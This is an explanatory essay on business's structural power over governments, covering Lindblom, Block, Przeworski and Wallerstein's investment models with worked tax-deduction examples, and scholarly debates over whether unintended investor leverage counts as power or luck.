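# The structural power of business over governments

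## What structural business power is

Structural power is the leverage that a firm or investor has because a government depends on its investment, lending or services, whether or not the firm does anything political. Suppose a finance minister has drafted a higher tax on company profits. No company has complained, because none has heard of the draft. But the minister expects firms to delay new plants and hiring if the tax comes in, and an election is eighteen months away, so the minister drops the plan. Companies escape the higher tax without having lobbied against it. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about how often real ministers behave this way, and how anyone would know if they did.

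The best-known version of the idea comes from Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), who began as an economist and became a leading political scientist at Yale. He and a Yale colleague, Robert Dahl, had earlier helped to found pluralism, the theory that public policy comes out of constant bargaining among many competing groups. According to Blokland's *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom still suggested in the 1960s that no group held a specially privileged place in this bargaining, and that if one did, a new pressure group would usually form to oppose it. By 1976 Dahl and Lindblom no longer believed this of business. Their new introduction to a book they had published in 1953, quoted in Manley's *Neo-Pluralism* (1983), calls the political role of businessmen "qualitatively different from that of any interest group". A year later Lindblom set out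 the full argument about what he called the privileged position of business in *Politics and Markets*, a comparison of the world's economic systems. He developed one part of it further in a 1982 article, "The Market as Prison".

### Lindblom's argument

In a market economy, private owners and managers decide where to put a plant, which technology to use, how to organise the work, what to pay and how much to invest. Other people's jobs, prices and living standards depend on these decisions. Blokland explains in *Politics is no Match for Business* that Lindblom saw business people as something close to public officials because they carry out tasks on which the whole society relies, though voters cannot dismiss them.

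A state can order a citizen to pay taxes or serve on a jury, but where firms are private, it ordinarily cannot order one to build a factory and has to make building attractive instead. According to Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, the central point of Lindblom's 1982 article is that the market is a system of inducements. These include tax breaks, subsidies, tariffs, roads, trained workers and public money for research. Lindblom thought economists had badly underrated them, because he believed the prospect of selling goods was not enough to bring about production on a modern scale. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books quotes him on the point: "On so slender a foundation no great productive system can be established."

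Officials depend on a healthy economy to stay in office, because unemployment, inflation or a slump can bring down a government. Every government therefore has reason to care how investors will react to its plans, in environmental and foreign policy as much as in taxation.

Lindblom inferred from this that an official who understands the government's dependence on business will give business what it needs without being asked. "He does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so," Lindblom wrote in 1977, and the official need not admire businessmen either. The sociologist Fred Block worked out this dependence in more detail the same year, as did later researchers who built formal models.

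The 1982 article also describes what happens to a government that goes ahead anyway. In Farrelly's example, a government doubles the minimum wage overnight. Employers hire fewer people, some investors send their money abroad, unemployment rises, and voters blame the party in office. This punishes the government, though nobody has to intend that or even think about politics. The prison in the article's title refers to this effect. In Farrelly's summary, Lindblom held that the market represses change without stopping it altogether. He argued that no democracy had ever arisen without a market system, but that no market society could become fully democratic.

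Blokland illustrates structural power with the car factory that Elon Musk's company Tesla built at Grünheide in Brandenburg, a German state of about two and a half million people that many residents had left since reunification. Tesla initially planned for 12,000 jobs. The project required new zoning plans, the clearing of a 300-hectare forest, access roads, a railway station two kilometres from the old one, and a great deal of water in the driest region of Germany. Brandenburg's leaders were delighted to have it. But Musk met them in person more than once, so the case combines ordinary political contact with the state's dependence on Tesla. That dependence also did not exempt Tesla from the law. The company had meant to start production in July 2021, but at the beginning of 2022 it still had only provisional permits, and the plant opened that March.

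### The terms

A village with one doctor shows structural power on a small scale. The doctor has never asked the council to clear snow from the surgery's road first, but it does so because everyone would suffer if the doctor left.

Instrumental power is the leverage a firm gains through political action such as lobbying, donations, campaigns and personal ties. A brewer uses it when he pays for the mayor's election posters and later calls the mayor about a licence. The oil company Mobil used it in February 1978, when it bought space in The New York Times to warn readers about Lindblom's *Politics and Markets*. Lindblom asked to reply, but according to Blokland, the newspaper told him that he too would have to buy an advertisement, which he could not afford.

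Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, distinguishes instrumental power, which is political, from structural power, which comes from the way markets react. The two can strengthen each other. Businesses regularly warn that a tax will hurt investment, and ministers are more likely to believe those with good access to the press or the ministry. Lobbying can therefore create a fear of market reactions where none existed before.

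Exit means moving investment, a legal home, residence or a service out of a jurisdiction. For example, a baker might close a shop on one side of a county line and reopen on the other, where the local tax is lower. An exit threat is a stated or expected intention to exit if a policy goes through. Good Authority, a political science website, gives the example of the Swedish industrialist Jacob Wallenberg, who told the Financial Times before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. Such a threat is easy to make and may work even if no one exits.

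An investment strike is a broad fall in investment in response to policy. Firms can coordinate one, but usually it is the sum of their separate decisions. If a town caps rents and forty landlords each put off roof repairs, that is an investment strike, even if none of them has spoken to another. Some cases are more deliberate. In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of the Obama years, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz describe firms that held back investment while demanding changes in policy.

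An anticipated reaction is a policymaker's forecast of how investors will respond to a policy, which the policymaker acts on before investors do anything. For example, a town treasurer might leave the tax on shops alone for fear that a supermarket will cancel its second branch. The treasurer may be wrong, since the supermarket might have built the branch anyway. Fairfield treats such beliefs as part of structural power, because investors have little hold over policymakers who do not expect a reform to damage investment. A firm can therefore gain leverage from a policymaker's fear even when that fear is mistaken.

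If the shop tax never appears in the council's minutes, it is a nondecision, meaning a policy that never reaches the agenda or that officials drop before any open conflict. Either structural or instrumental power can produce a nondecision. *Business power and tax reform*, a comparison of Chile and Argentina, attributes the absence of two reforms from Chile's agenda to strong instrumental power. One reform concerned company taxes, and the other concerned the tax agency's access to bank records.

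### Early objections

Lindblom wrote of "business" as though it were one actor, and critics answered that it is many actors with different interests. The for-profit sector employs most American workers, and its firms range from corner shops to oil companies. Steelmakers want steel tariffs that carmakers oppose. Lindblom knew this, and maintained only that business tends to agree on the largest questions, such as private property and the autonomy of the corporation. A better answer is that the structural part of his argument does not require agreement. If a reform makes most investments less profitable, owners will cut back separately and the government will face the combined drop in investment. But many policies help some firms and hurt others, and where the winners expand as the losers shrink, the argument gives no clear prediction. It is strongest for measures that affect investment broadly,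 or for a single firm so large that a government cannot ignore its loss.

Business also loses fairly often. Vogel (1983), in *The Power of Business in America*, reappraised the claim that business has a privileged position. Vogel (1987), in *The new political science of corporate power*, described the rival pluralist view that business power rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy, the skill of particular companies and the strength of their opponents. Lindblom's account allows for defeats, since he claimed only that business gets "a great deal", but changes in business power over time are harder for it to explain. In 1977 he thought that business had been losing privileges to government, very slowly, for decades; Blokland points out that the trend soon reversed. Governments depended on private investment throughout, so this dependence cannot explain why business lost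 ground in one period and gained it in the next, unless the dependence grew, for instance because capital had become easier to move.

Another criticism is that Lindblom blamed executives for what markets do. If consumers steer firms, as economists have often supposed, then a manager who closes a plant is only responding to customers' choices. Lindblom replied in the book that customers have only a veto. They can refuse a product, but the producer decides what to offer them, and the market doesn't determine whether to seek profit this year or in ten years, or which of several workable sites to choose. This seems right for large companies with money to spare, but less convincing for a small firm in a crowded trade. The dispute matters less in the 1982 version of the argument, because even if competition leaves the manager no choice, and therefore blameless, the minister still has to explain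 the closed plant. There is a separate dispute over whether leverage that nobody intends should be called power.

Some reviewers thought the account was too specific to the United States. Skidelsky (1978), in *Preceptoral*, thought the account of a business veto was largely justified there, and said the business lobby had just sabotaged President Carter's energy policy in Congress. (This is an example of instrumental power, since it involved lobbying.) He thought the account was less true of Europe, where unions and governments could push back. Cedric Sandford, in a review quoted by Blokland, wrote that British unions seemed to control output and employment about as much as business did.

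Lindblom had anticipated this. He suggested that a market economy may need such a large imbalance in favour of business that even a modest challenge upsets growth, and that Britain's stagnation might be an example. Blokland thinks the later defeat of the British unions under Margaret Thatcher proved him right. Aaron Wildavsky, an expert on public administration, likened Lindblom's position to Catch-22, because it implies that democracy suffers when business gets its way and the economy suffers when it doesn't. Lindblom's argument can accommodate both strong and weak unions, so it needs some outcome that would count against it, most obviously a country that constrains business severely for a long time and still attracts investment.

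Manley criticized Dahl and Lindblom from the left. He argued that they now deplored the inequality of American society and called for major structural reform, but continued to deny that class had any special importance and to trust in small, gradual changes. In his view, they were still defending many of the arrangements that produced the results they disliked.

Lindblom's remedy also drew criticism. He had suggested that government could buy firms' acceptance of public control by guaranteeing their profits, much as the Pentagon does with arms makers. McNaugher (1980), in *Business and Bureaucracy*, agreed that defence contractors accept close supervision, but pointed out that many have no other customer. Some suppliers with civilian buyers had left defence work, partly to escape the paperwork. Controlling firms that can sell elsewhere would therefore be expensive. This objection weakens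 Lindblom's remedy more than his diagnosis, since it is another case of government having to pay for cooperation it cannot command.

It also suggests that the firm is sometimes the one that cannot leave. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) argues more generally that business and government depend on each other. The American government depends on its giant banks, but the largest of them also depend on the government, because they earn most of their money in the United States under rules that American officials write. Culpepper argues that scholars of business power have tended to look only at governments' dependence on business.

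### Why the evidence comes in pieces

Suppose a historian later obtains the finance ministry's files and finds no letter from a company, no note of a meeting, and perhaps not even the draft of the tax. There could be several reasons why the tax was never introduced. The minister may have feared that investment would fall, feared the voters, or never much wanted the tax. Or an adviser with friends in industry may have persuaded the ministry years earlier that such taxes always fail, which would be an indirect form of instrumental power. Researchers usually study influence by counting donations, meetings and votes, but here the count would be zero both for an investor the minister dares not upset and for one the minister has never thought about.

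Researchers have therefore used several methods, each with its own limits. A formal model can show that officials who depend on investment would give way, but not that actual officials do. Interviews and archives can show what a minister expected, provided the plan got far enough for someone to record or remember it. Bond prices and capital flows reflect how investors reacted to the policies they learned of, and contain little information about policies that were never made public. Statistics across many countries can show that taxes and capital mobility move together, but not what any government feared. In an experiment, a researcher can change a single expectation and see whether the official's choice changes, though the official usually has no real economy at stake.

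## Theories and formal models of why governments depend on investors

In 1977 Fred Block asked how thousands of firms could set limits on a government when each decided for itself and thought mostly about profit. Block was then a new assistant professor who had spent ten years in the student and anti-war movements. The socialist magazine Jacobin reprinted his essay, *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, in 2020 with an epilogue in which Block lists the events that shaped the essay, including the 1973 coup against Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende.

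### Business confidence as a veto

Block was arguing with fellow Marxists. Orthodox Marxists treated the state as a tool of the capitalist class. Others answered that the state needs some independence, because it must sometimes act against particular capitalists for the good of capitalism as a whole, for instance by controlling prices. But they assumed that capitalists would rein in a state that went too far, and Block thought capitalists lacked the unity and political understanding to do so. He proposed a division of labour in which capitalists look after their profits, while the people who run the government, whom he called state managers, look after economic and political order because their own positions depend on it.

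Like Lindblom, Block began with the idea that officials need a healthy economy and therefore need private investment. He also pointed out that a slump reduces tax revenue and makes it harder for governments to borrow.

Before investing, a firm looks at specific conditions such as wages and the size of its market. It also judges the general climate, including whether the country is stable and whether taxes are likely to rise. Block used the term "business confidence" for the sum of these judgments across the economy. Investment falls when confidence falls, so state managers avoid policies that would damage confidence. They also try to encourage investment. For example, they might run a welfare programme in a way that keeps certain industries supplied with cheap labour.

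Business confidence works as a veto even though nobody plans it. In Block's account, a firm that expects higher taxes cancels a project because the project no longer looks worth the money, so the firm sacrifices nothing. An organised boycott would be harder to keep up, because each firm would have to pass up profitable projects while its rivals took them. Lobbying, donations and business people in government posts also help capitalists, but Block considered them "the icing on the cake of class rule".

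The essay describes a left-wing government that wins an election and attempts large reforms. Block based this scenario on several cases, including Allende's Chile. Currency traders expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can calm them by promising orthodox policies. If it presses on instead, businesses raise prices to protect their profits, money leaves the country, and foreign lenders hold back. To shield the economy, the government controls prices, imports and foreign exchange. Owners at home can then no longer set their own prices or move their savings to safety, so they stop investing too. Unemployment and shortages follow. The government must then either retreat or take over private firms, and it has not prepared its voters for a takeover. It falls through an election, defections in parliament or a coup.

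Block acknowledged that a hostile press and some conspirators usually play a part, but thought conspiracies "basically superfluous" because ordinary business decisions would paralyse the government anyway. The cases behind the scenario cannot establish this, because where investors and conspirators both acted, the government's fall does not show that investors alone would have brought it down.

### When the veto weakens

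The large growth of states during the twentieth century is puzzling if business confidence drops whenever the state expands. Block attributed much of this growth to pressure from workers, who demanded schools, public health measures and shorter hours. State managers made concessions because they feared unrest and because a larger state gave them more power. They also feared falling investment, so they shaped the concessions to offend investors as little as possible. According to Block, the largest reforms came during major wars, deep depressions and postwar reconstruction, when falling business confidence no longer constrained governments.

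In a major war the government usually controls the movement of money across borders, and military orders keep factories busy whether or not private owners feel confident. A firm that disrupted the economy would also look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment has already collapsed, so the threat of a further fall matters less, and voters badly want a recovery. But a successful recovery restores business's veto over policy. Business then campaigns to undo the reforms, and state managers tend to keep the ones that help the economy run.

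Block's main example is Franklin Roosevelt, who took the United States off the gold standard in 1933. Block argues that this would ordinarily have caused massive capital flight. But owners of capital still considered the United States a safe haven and were not ready to move their money to less stable countries. Roosevelt's government later introduced old-age pensions and unemployment insurance and strengthened the unions.

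Structural power therefore depends on more than how badly a government needs investment. Roosevelt needed it desperately, but investors had already withdrawn so much that they could do little further damage, and they had few better places to put their money.

### From wage bargaining to taxes

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used economic models to work out how much a government could redistribute before investment fell, which Block had not done. Przeworski had lived in Chile during Allende's first year in office. He told Munck (2003), in the interview *Adam Przeworski*, that this led him to ask whether socialists could transform a capitalist society gradually by winning elections and passing reforms. Wallerstein had taken Przeworski's course on the Marxist theory of the state at the University of Chicago. According to Frieden and Przeworski's *General Introduction*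 to Wallerstein's selected works, both men concluded that the theory rested on a poor understanding of the capitalist economy. Wallerstein went to Chicago's economics department, a stronghold of free-market thinking, to understand it better.

Their first model, published in 1982, concerned wages. A single union representing all workers chooses what share of output goes to labour, and identical competing firms then decide how much to invest. The union anticipates the firms' response when it chooses, which makes this a Stackelberg model. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits. If a higher labour share leads firms to invest less, workers gain income now and lose some later.

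Suppose, for example, that output is 100, firms invest all their profits, and a union can take either 70 or 80 for its members. Taking 80 gives them 10 more this year, but firms invest 10 less. If that investment would have added 2 a year to output, and workers would have received 70% of the addition, they lose 1.4 a year from then on. After a little over seven years, their losses exceed their gain. A patient union would therefore settle for 70, though it might take 80, as an impatient union would, if new investment added very little to output.

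Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that moderation was rational for a union if everyone was patient enough and investment was productive enough, unless workers could take over the firms and run them. They were answering critics on the left who explained moderation by saying that labour leaders had betrayed the workers or that capitalists had fooled them. In their model, the union holds back because it anticipates how capitalists would react. Frieden and Przeworski add that Przeworski and Wallerstein extended the argument to a labour government, which would have a similar reason to restrain its taxes on capitalists.

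Przeworski and Wallerstein's *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) examines the claim that every government under capitalism must protect the essential interests of people who own productive wealth. It opens by asking whether a government can steer the economy against these owners' wishes. The paper considers how consumption is divided between wage earners and owners. The government can change this division through taxes and transfers, and owners may change how much they invest in response.

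The paper concludes that the state does not depend on capital in a static sense, when comparing situations in which policies are already in force. With suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. But the state may still depend on capital in a dynamic sense, which takes account of the time before a policy takes effect. A policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while investors are expecting the policy.

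The static result differs from the earlier one about unions because a government can design a tax that takes profits from owners without discouraging new investment, whereas a higher labour share makes each new plant less profitable.

In *Popular sovereignty, State autonomy, and private property*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1986) defined a people as sovereign if its choices are limited only by conditions independent of anyone's will. By this definition, a drought does not make a people less sovereign, but an owner's refusal to invest can, because the owner could have chosen otherwise. The static result removes much of the limit that owners place on decisions about how to divide income, but the dynamic result restores some of it.

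### How a tax can spare investment

A simple tax deduction can produce the effect that the static result requires. Suppose an investment of 100 returns 10 a year. Without the deduction, a 40% tax on profits takes 4 of the 10 and cuts the return from 10% to 6%. An owner who could earn 8% elsewhere would then turn the project down.

If the firm may instead subtract the whole 100 from its taxable profits in the year it invests, a 40% tax rate saves it 40 in tax, so the project costs it 60. It still keeps 6 a year after tax, which is a 10% return on 60, the same as without the tax. The tax therefore does not affect whether the project is worthwhile. The same would be true at a 90% rate, when the firm would pay 10 for the project and keep 1 a year.

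The government has in effect bought two-fifths of the project. It gives up 40 in revenue at the start and collects 4 a year afterwards. It gains more from an unusually profitable project, such as a mine that returns 30 a year and so pays it 12 a year for the same 40. It also taxes the income from plants built before the tax existed, for which it never gave a deduction. A government can therefore take a good deal from owners without discouraging new investment. However, the firm needs other profits from which to deduct the 100, so a new company without any gets no immediate help unless the government pays it the 40 in cash.

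The deduction protects investment only if the tax rate stays the same. Suppose a firm buys a project for 100 that earns 10 a year before tax. The tax rate is 20% when the firm invests, and the firm expects the rate to rise to 40%. The deduction saves 20, so the project costs 80, but the later tax leaves 6 a year, a return of 7.5%.

| Tax treatment | Cost to the firm | Yearly profit after tax | Return |
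|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 40% tax, no deduction | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| 40% tax, full immediate deduction | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Deduction at 20%, then a 40% tax | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |

With a full deduction, the return after tax equals the return before tax multiplied by (1 − the later tax rate) and divided by (1 − the rate at the time of the deduction). If the two rates are equal, the returns before and after tax are the same. Here the rate rises from 20% to 40%, so a 10% return before tax becomes 10% × 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5% after tax.

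A firm can avoid the loss by waiting, because once the new rate applies the project will cost it 60 instead of 80. If the rise is eighteen months away, the firm waits, giving up 12 in profit, at 8 a year, to save 20. If the rise is three years away, waiting would mean giving up 24, so the firm builds now (leaving aside what its money could earn in the meantime). Investment therefore falls most when the rise is close, and picks up once the rise has happened.

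This timing matters to the finance minister with an election in eighteen months. Suppose the draft tax includes a full deduction and takes effect just after the vote. Firms would postpone projects before the election and start them afterwards, possibly under a different minister. The minister therefore has a reason to drop a tax that would do no lasting harm to investment.

The government could remove the reason to wait by letting firms that invest now deduct at 40% straight away, which would cost it another 20 per project. But an opposition party that leads the polls and promises a higher tax may depress investment before it has the power to change the deduction. A government could also raise the tax without warning, though investors might then expect more surprises.

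A full deduction for investment also does not keep every firm from leaving. Suppose a firm owns a patent and needs only one factory to use it, which costs 100 and returns 30 a year. Under the 40% tax with a full deduction, the firm pays 60 for the factory and keeps 18 a year. It can put the remaining 40 into an ordinary project at 10%, which brings its yearly income to 22. In a country with no profit tax, it would pay 100 for the factory and keep 30. An ordinary project gives the firm no such reason to move, because it earns 10% on the firm's own money in either country. Models of tax competition describe what governments do when firms can choose between countries in this way.

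### Why business wins in some years and loses in others

In *Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987), Vogel argues that Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions matter to the economy and underestimated politicians' means of influencing them. The deduction is one such means. Vogel also points out that business people are not the only ones who need inducements to do their jobs. Nurses who leave badly paid posts one by one, for example, can put pressure on a government without organising. Business therefore has more structural power than most groups, to a degree that depends on how many people its decisions affect and how easily it can go elsewhere.

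In a note, Vogel cites an estimate from The Economist that companies with twenty or fewer employees created two-thirds of new American jobs between 1968 and 1976. This counts against the idea that governments depend mainly on a few giant corporations. It is a weaker objection to Block's argument, because many small employers can lose confidence at the same time without knowing one another.

The more serious objection is that a constant dependence on investors cannot explain why business wins in some years and loses in others. Vogel's historical work supports this objection. According to *The Corporate Class in American Politics*, American corporations suffered a series of political defeats in the 1960s and into the 1970s, when the government created agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Their influence recovered in the second half of the 1970s. Dissent's *Business in American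 Politics*, a review of Vogel's book *Fluctuating Fortunes*, describes the book as an unequalled record of these shifts. The pluralist explanations that Vogel described can account for these shifts more easily.

The usual reply is that this dependence varies, partly because capital can become easier to move. Suppose a 40% tax with no deduction leaves owners with a 6% return at home, when they could earn 8% abroad. If moving and managing the money costs three percentage points a year, they would keep only 5% abroad, so they stay. If better communications or looser currency controls cut that cost to one point, they would keep 7%, and many would leave even though the tax and the government's need for investment had not changed.

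Dependence also varies with the business cycle. Block expected investors to lose their veto in a depression, but Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, found that low business investment went with lower corporate tax burdens, especially in economic crises. They may both be right, if business gains leverage as the economy weakens but loses it once the slump becomes very deep. In an ordinary recession, a government is anxious for investment and still has plenty to lose, so it makes concessions. In a collapse like that of the early 1930s, most of the loss has already happened. Swank's data cover 1965 to 1984, which included severe recessions but nothing on the scale of the Great Depression.

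Investors' leverage also depends on the policy. A rule that requires filters on existing power stations costs their owners money, but the stations cannot move, and the owners will keep running them as long as sales cover the running costs. An expected tax on future projects, however, can reduce investment at once. A government might therefore defeat business over the filters and give way over the tax in the same year. The dynamic result of the 1988 model implies that investors' leverage over even a single policy can be strong before the policy takes effect and weak afterwards.

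This reply would be circular if researchers inferred dependence from the outcome, calling it high whenever business won. They have to measure dependence separately, for instance by capital controls, unemployment or the share of investment that could move, and then check whether policy favours business more when dependence is higher. The United States in the 1970s is a poor test because the economy weakened while corporations became much better organised for politics. Either change could explain the recovery in business influence, the first through structural power and the second through instrumental power. A better test would compare times or places in which capital became easier to move while lobbying stayed about the same.

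### What the models leave open

A model can show when a minister has good reason to fear investors. The policy must make new investment less attractive, or investors must expect it to. Investors must also have a better option for their money, even if that is only to wait. Finally, the resulting fall in investment must hurt the government before the policy's benefits arrive. In the example of the deduction, the minister with an election in eighteen months has reason to worry, while a minister with four years left could wait for investment to recover and take credit for the recovery.

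These conditions may not hold in a particular country. A firm may need the new factory now, whatever the tax rate, because its old one is full, or it may not believe that the tax will pass. The minister may not have worked out how firms would respond, and may be relying on a colleague's warning or a memory of the last crisis. If officials drop a policy because of a mistaken forecast, a model that assumes accurate forecasts cannot explain their decision.

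## Whether power needs intent or action

In 1937 Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described the "rule of anticipated reactions". People often do what someone else wants because they expect that person to react badly if they don't. The finance minister who dropped the draft tax did this. Scholars disagree about whether the investors were powerful or only lucky, and therefore about whether anyone can hold them responsible for the lost tax.

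### Issues that never come up

Success is a poor measure of power when actors adjust their proposals to the reactions they anticipate. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, imagine a president who sends Congress only the bills that most members will accept. Congress passes them all, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress, because the president chose the bills to suit its members. Similarly, a business lobby may get everything it requests because it requests only what ministers would grant anyway. A minister may also look independent of investors because no budget ever upsets them, even though the minister trimmed every budget to avoid a quarrel.

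In their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised pluralists such as Dahl, who had studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by looking at whose proposals succeeded. They argued that this method misses issues that never come to a decision. They claimed that a person also exercises power by working to confine public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to him (quoted in Fuchs and Lederer, *The Power of Business*, 2007).

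The 1963 article takes an example from a study of a small American town. The school administrators had complaints but kept quiet, although nobody had ever ruled against them. They knew that most residents held rural values, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held office. Bachrach and Baratz argued that even when there is no decision to observe, a researcher can still find the complaint and the customs that suppressed it. Matthew Crenson later tried to do this for air pollution in American cities.

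Their definition of power is narrower than this example suggests. A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives way for fear that A will take away something B values more than what B would gain by refusing. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. The sentry has power over the man if the man stops because he fears the gun, but not if he stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, since the gun then makes no difference.

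The finance minister wanted the tax but gave it up for fear of losing investment, which fits most of this definition. But Bachrach and Baratz also required A to communicate clearly what B must do, and silent investors do not. They did not apply this requirement consistently, since they thought the town's leaders could exercise power over the administrators "indirectly and unconsciously". They also described misanticipated reactions, in which B grudgingly does what A seems to want, then finds that A wanted something else or never meant to punish anyone. A minister who drops a tax that firms would have tolerated has made this mistake.

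The British theorist Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that power can prevent people from having a grievance at all. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) describe how this can happen over time. One side wins an open conflict and uses its victory to control the agenda, and eventually the other side stops objecting. Their example is John Gaventa's study of Appalachia, where miners who had once fought the mine owners later acquiesced.

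They also cite the campaign to repeal the American estate tax. Republicans often presented repeal as help for small farmers, though farm property was only a tiny share of the taxed assets and the very rich stood to gain most. A voter who believed the message might oppose the tax without feeling they had lost anything. This campaign was deliberate, so it is an example of instrumental power. Structural power might have a similar effect if people who have watched plants close after tax rises stop asking for higher taxes. But those people may have judged, correctly, that the tax was not worth the lost jobs. To tell resignation from good judgment, a researcher would need evidence of what these people would want if the plants could not leave.

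### The case for calling it luck

In a 1980 article, the political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished power from luck. He defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying increases that probability. He held that power depends on how much opposition you can overcome.

Suppose a firm has a 70% chance of a tax cut if it does nothing and an 80% chance if it lobbies. Its luck is the 70%, and its decisiveness is the ten percentage points that lobbying adds. Then a hostile government takes office, and the firm's chance drops to 5% whether or not it lobbies. The firm had been lucky to have a friendly government, but it had little power.

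The political scientist Keith Dowding applied the idea to capitalists. He defined social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives. People who get what they want without having to act, because of how society is structured, have what he called systematic luck. He did not mean chance, and told New Philosopher that most people would think someone who won $1 million at 1,000 to 1 luckier than someone who won $1,000 at ten million to one. In his view, capitalists are lucky to live in a system where competing parties depend on the economy to win elections, though he added that politicians may also fear that business would intervene.

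Distinguishing luck from power helps avoid what Dowding called the "blame fallacy", the assumption that if one group is powerless, another must be holding it down. Taxpayers may lose to investors simply because millions of people find it hard to organise. Lukes and Haglund reply that power often creates this difficulty, for example where companies face only mild penalties for breaking the laws that protect union organisers. The distinction also matters for remedies, since limits on donations and lobbying will achieve little if investors benefit without donating or lobbying. It also leads Dowding to predict that people who are lucky but not powerful will be unable to respond when someone challenges their interests.

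### A tax cut that nobody requested

Suppose a minister cuts the tax on profits from 30% to 25% for fear that firms will invest elsewhere, though no firm has asked for the cut. The cut benefits a carmaker that would otherwise have built its next plant abroad. It also benefits a bakery whose owner has to stay near elderly parents and would not have moved at any tax rate. Abizadeh (2025) uses a similar pair of cases in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*.

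By Dowding's definition, neither firm exercised power, because neither deliberately changed the minister's incentives. But if the minister had raised the tax, the carmaker would have built abroad and the minister might have had to back down, while the bakery would have had to pay. The carmaker can therefore respond to a challenge, if an ordinary business decision counts as a response. Lukes and Haglund think it does, because capitalists can constrain politicians "simply by pursuing the normal business of capitalism".

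Barry also rejected Dowding's conclusion about capitalists. In *Capitalists Rule Ok?*, Barry (2002) argued that anyone who thinks voters have power over politicians, or consumers over producers, must accept that owners of capital have power over governments. Shoppers who switch to a cheaper soap rarely mean to change how factories make soap, but manufacturers watch sales and adjust. Investors affect ministers in much the same way. Dowding accepted that voters collectively have power over governments. Barry (2003) replied in *Capitalists Rule. OK?* that only "ad hoc and arbitrary" limits on the concept of power could then exclude capitalists.

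This argument is about consistency, so a critic could avoid it by denying that consumers have power either. It also concerns groups, since one shopper has almost no power over a soap manufacturer, however much shoppers have together. In a later reply to critics, Dowding likewise links powerlessness to the difficulty of acting as a group.

Another answer to Dowding is that the luck of business can result from its earlier efforts. *Luck, Systematic Luck and Business Power* (Hindmoor and McGeechan, 2013) raises the possibility that business works hard to reach a position where it gets what it wants without trying, since lobbying can change the law in ways that increase structural power years later. Banks might, for instance, have persuaded an earlier government to lift its limits on moving money abroad, which is why the minister now fears capital flight. Someone who studied only this year's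 budget would miss that lobbying and see only luck. Lukes and Haglund make the related argument that political choices must affect how much power capitalists have, because Scandinavia differs from other capitalist societies in its welfare provision and distribution of income.

However, the carmaker may have had no part in the banks' campaign. Abizadeh also points out that using power in the past to build a favourable position is different from using power now. He therefore tests for present structural power by asking whether outcomes would change if the beneficiary wanted something else. For example, you are lucky if a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, but you have power if the neighbour waters it because you want it watered and have high standing in the community.

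The carmaker passes this test, and Abizadeh thinks someone like the baker does too. The baker's wishes have no effect on the minister, but they tend to change along with the wishes of owners who can move. If small firms came to need better-educated workers, they might all prefer higher taxes to pay for schools. The government would then raise taxes to keep the mobile firms, and the baker would again be satisfied.

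This seems to stretch the concept too far. If the baker alone came to want higher taxes, perhaps to fund care for the elderly parents, taxes would not rise. The baker is better described as lucky in Barry's original sense, like a small country whose interests happen to match those of a powerful friend. "Luck" describes the carmaker's position poorly, because the minister cut the tax partly because of what the carmaker itself would have done otherwise.

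### What policymakers believe

Stephen Bell, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, argues that business has structural power only to the extent that policymakers perceive it. On this view, the same factory could give the carmaker great leverage over an anxious minister and none over a confident one. The view also easily explains cases in which policymakers misjudge how business would react.

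Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, object that Bell and his co-author Andrew Hindmoor give economic structures no causal power of their own. Marsh and colleagues think structures can shape what officials do without the officials recognising it. Officials' actions can in turn change the structures, so researchers need to follow both over time.

Suppose a confident minister raises the tax. The carmaker builds its plant abroad and the region loses jobs, which makes the next minister more careful. Beliefs explain why the first minister raised the tax, but not why the carmaker built abroad. Bell's view therefore explains a single decision better than a series of them.

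Ministers are also less likely to discover that they have overestimated the risk of firms leaving than that they have underestimated it. If they drop a tax to keep firms from leaving, they never learn whether the firms would have stayed anyway, whereas if they keep the tax, they see whether firms leave. Unfounded fear of losing investors may therefore last longer than unfounded confidence, and give business more leverage than its actual ability to leave would.

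Bell and Hindmoor (2024), in *Business politics is usually about attempts to exert influence rather than power*, use evidence from Australia to defend the everyday distinction between influence and power. Bachrach and Baratz had made a version of this distinction, reserving "power" for cases with a threat of serious loss. In their version, an executive whom a minister admires may have influence, while one whose plant the minister fears losing has power. In practice, the same executive may have both, and even the minister may not know which mattered.

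### Intent, choice and agency

Much of the disagreement about structural power comes from confusing three requirements: that the holder of power intends the effect, could have acted otherwise, and is an agent at all.

| Account of power | Must intend the effect? | Must be able to act otherwise? | Must be an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowding's social power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bachrach and Baratz | Usually | Yes | Yes |
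| Lukes and Haglund | No | Yes | Yes |
| Abizadeh's structural power | No | No | Yes |
| Lindblom's market as a prison | No | No | No |

Dowding requires intent because he defines social power as deliberate. Lukes and Haglund reject this and suggest that investors exercise power when their decisions put strangers out of work. Abizadeh doesn't require intent either, but he does require that the power holder favour the outcome. A man who takes out his wallet to give to a beggar may cause his own robbery, but nobody would call that an exercise of his power. On Abizadeh's account, investors who accidentally bring down a government they like likewise cause its fall without exercising power over it.

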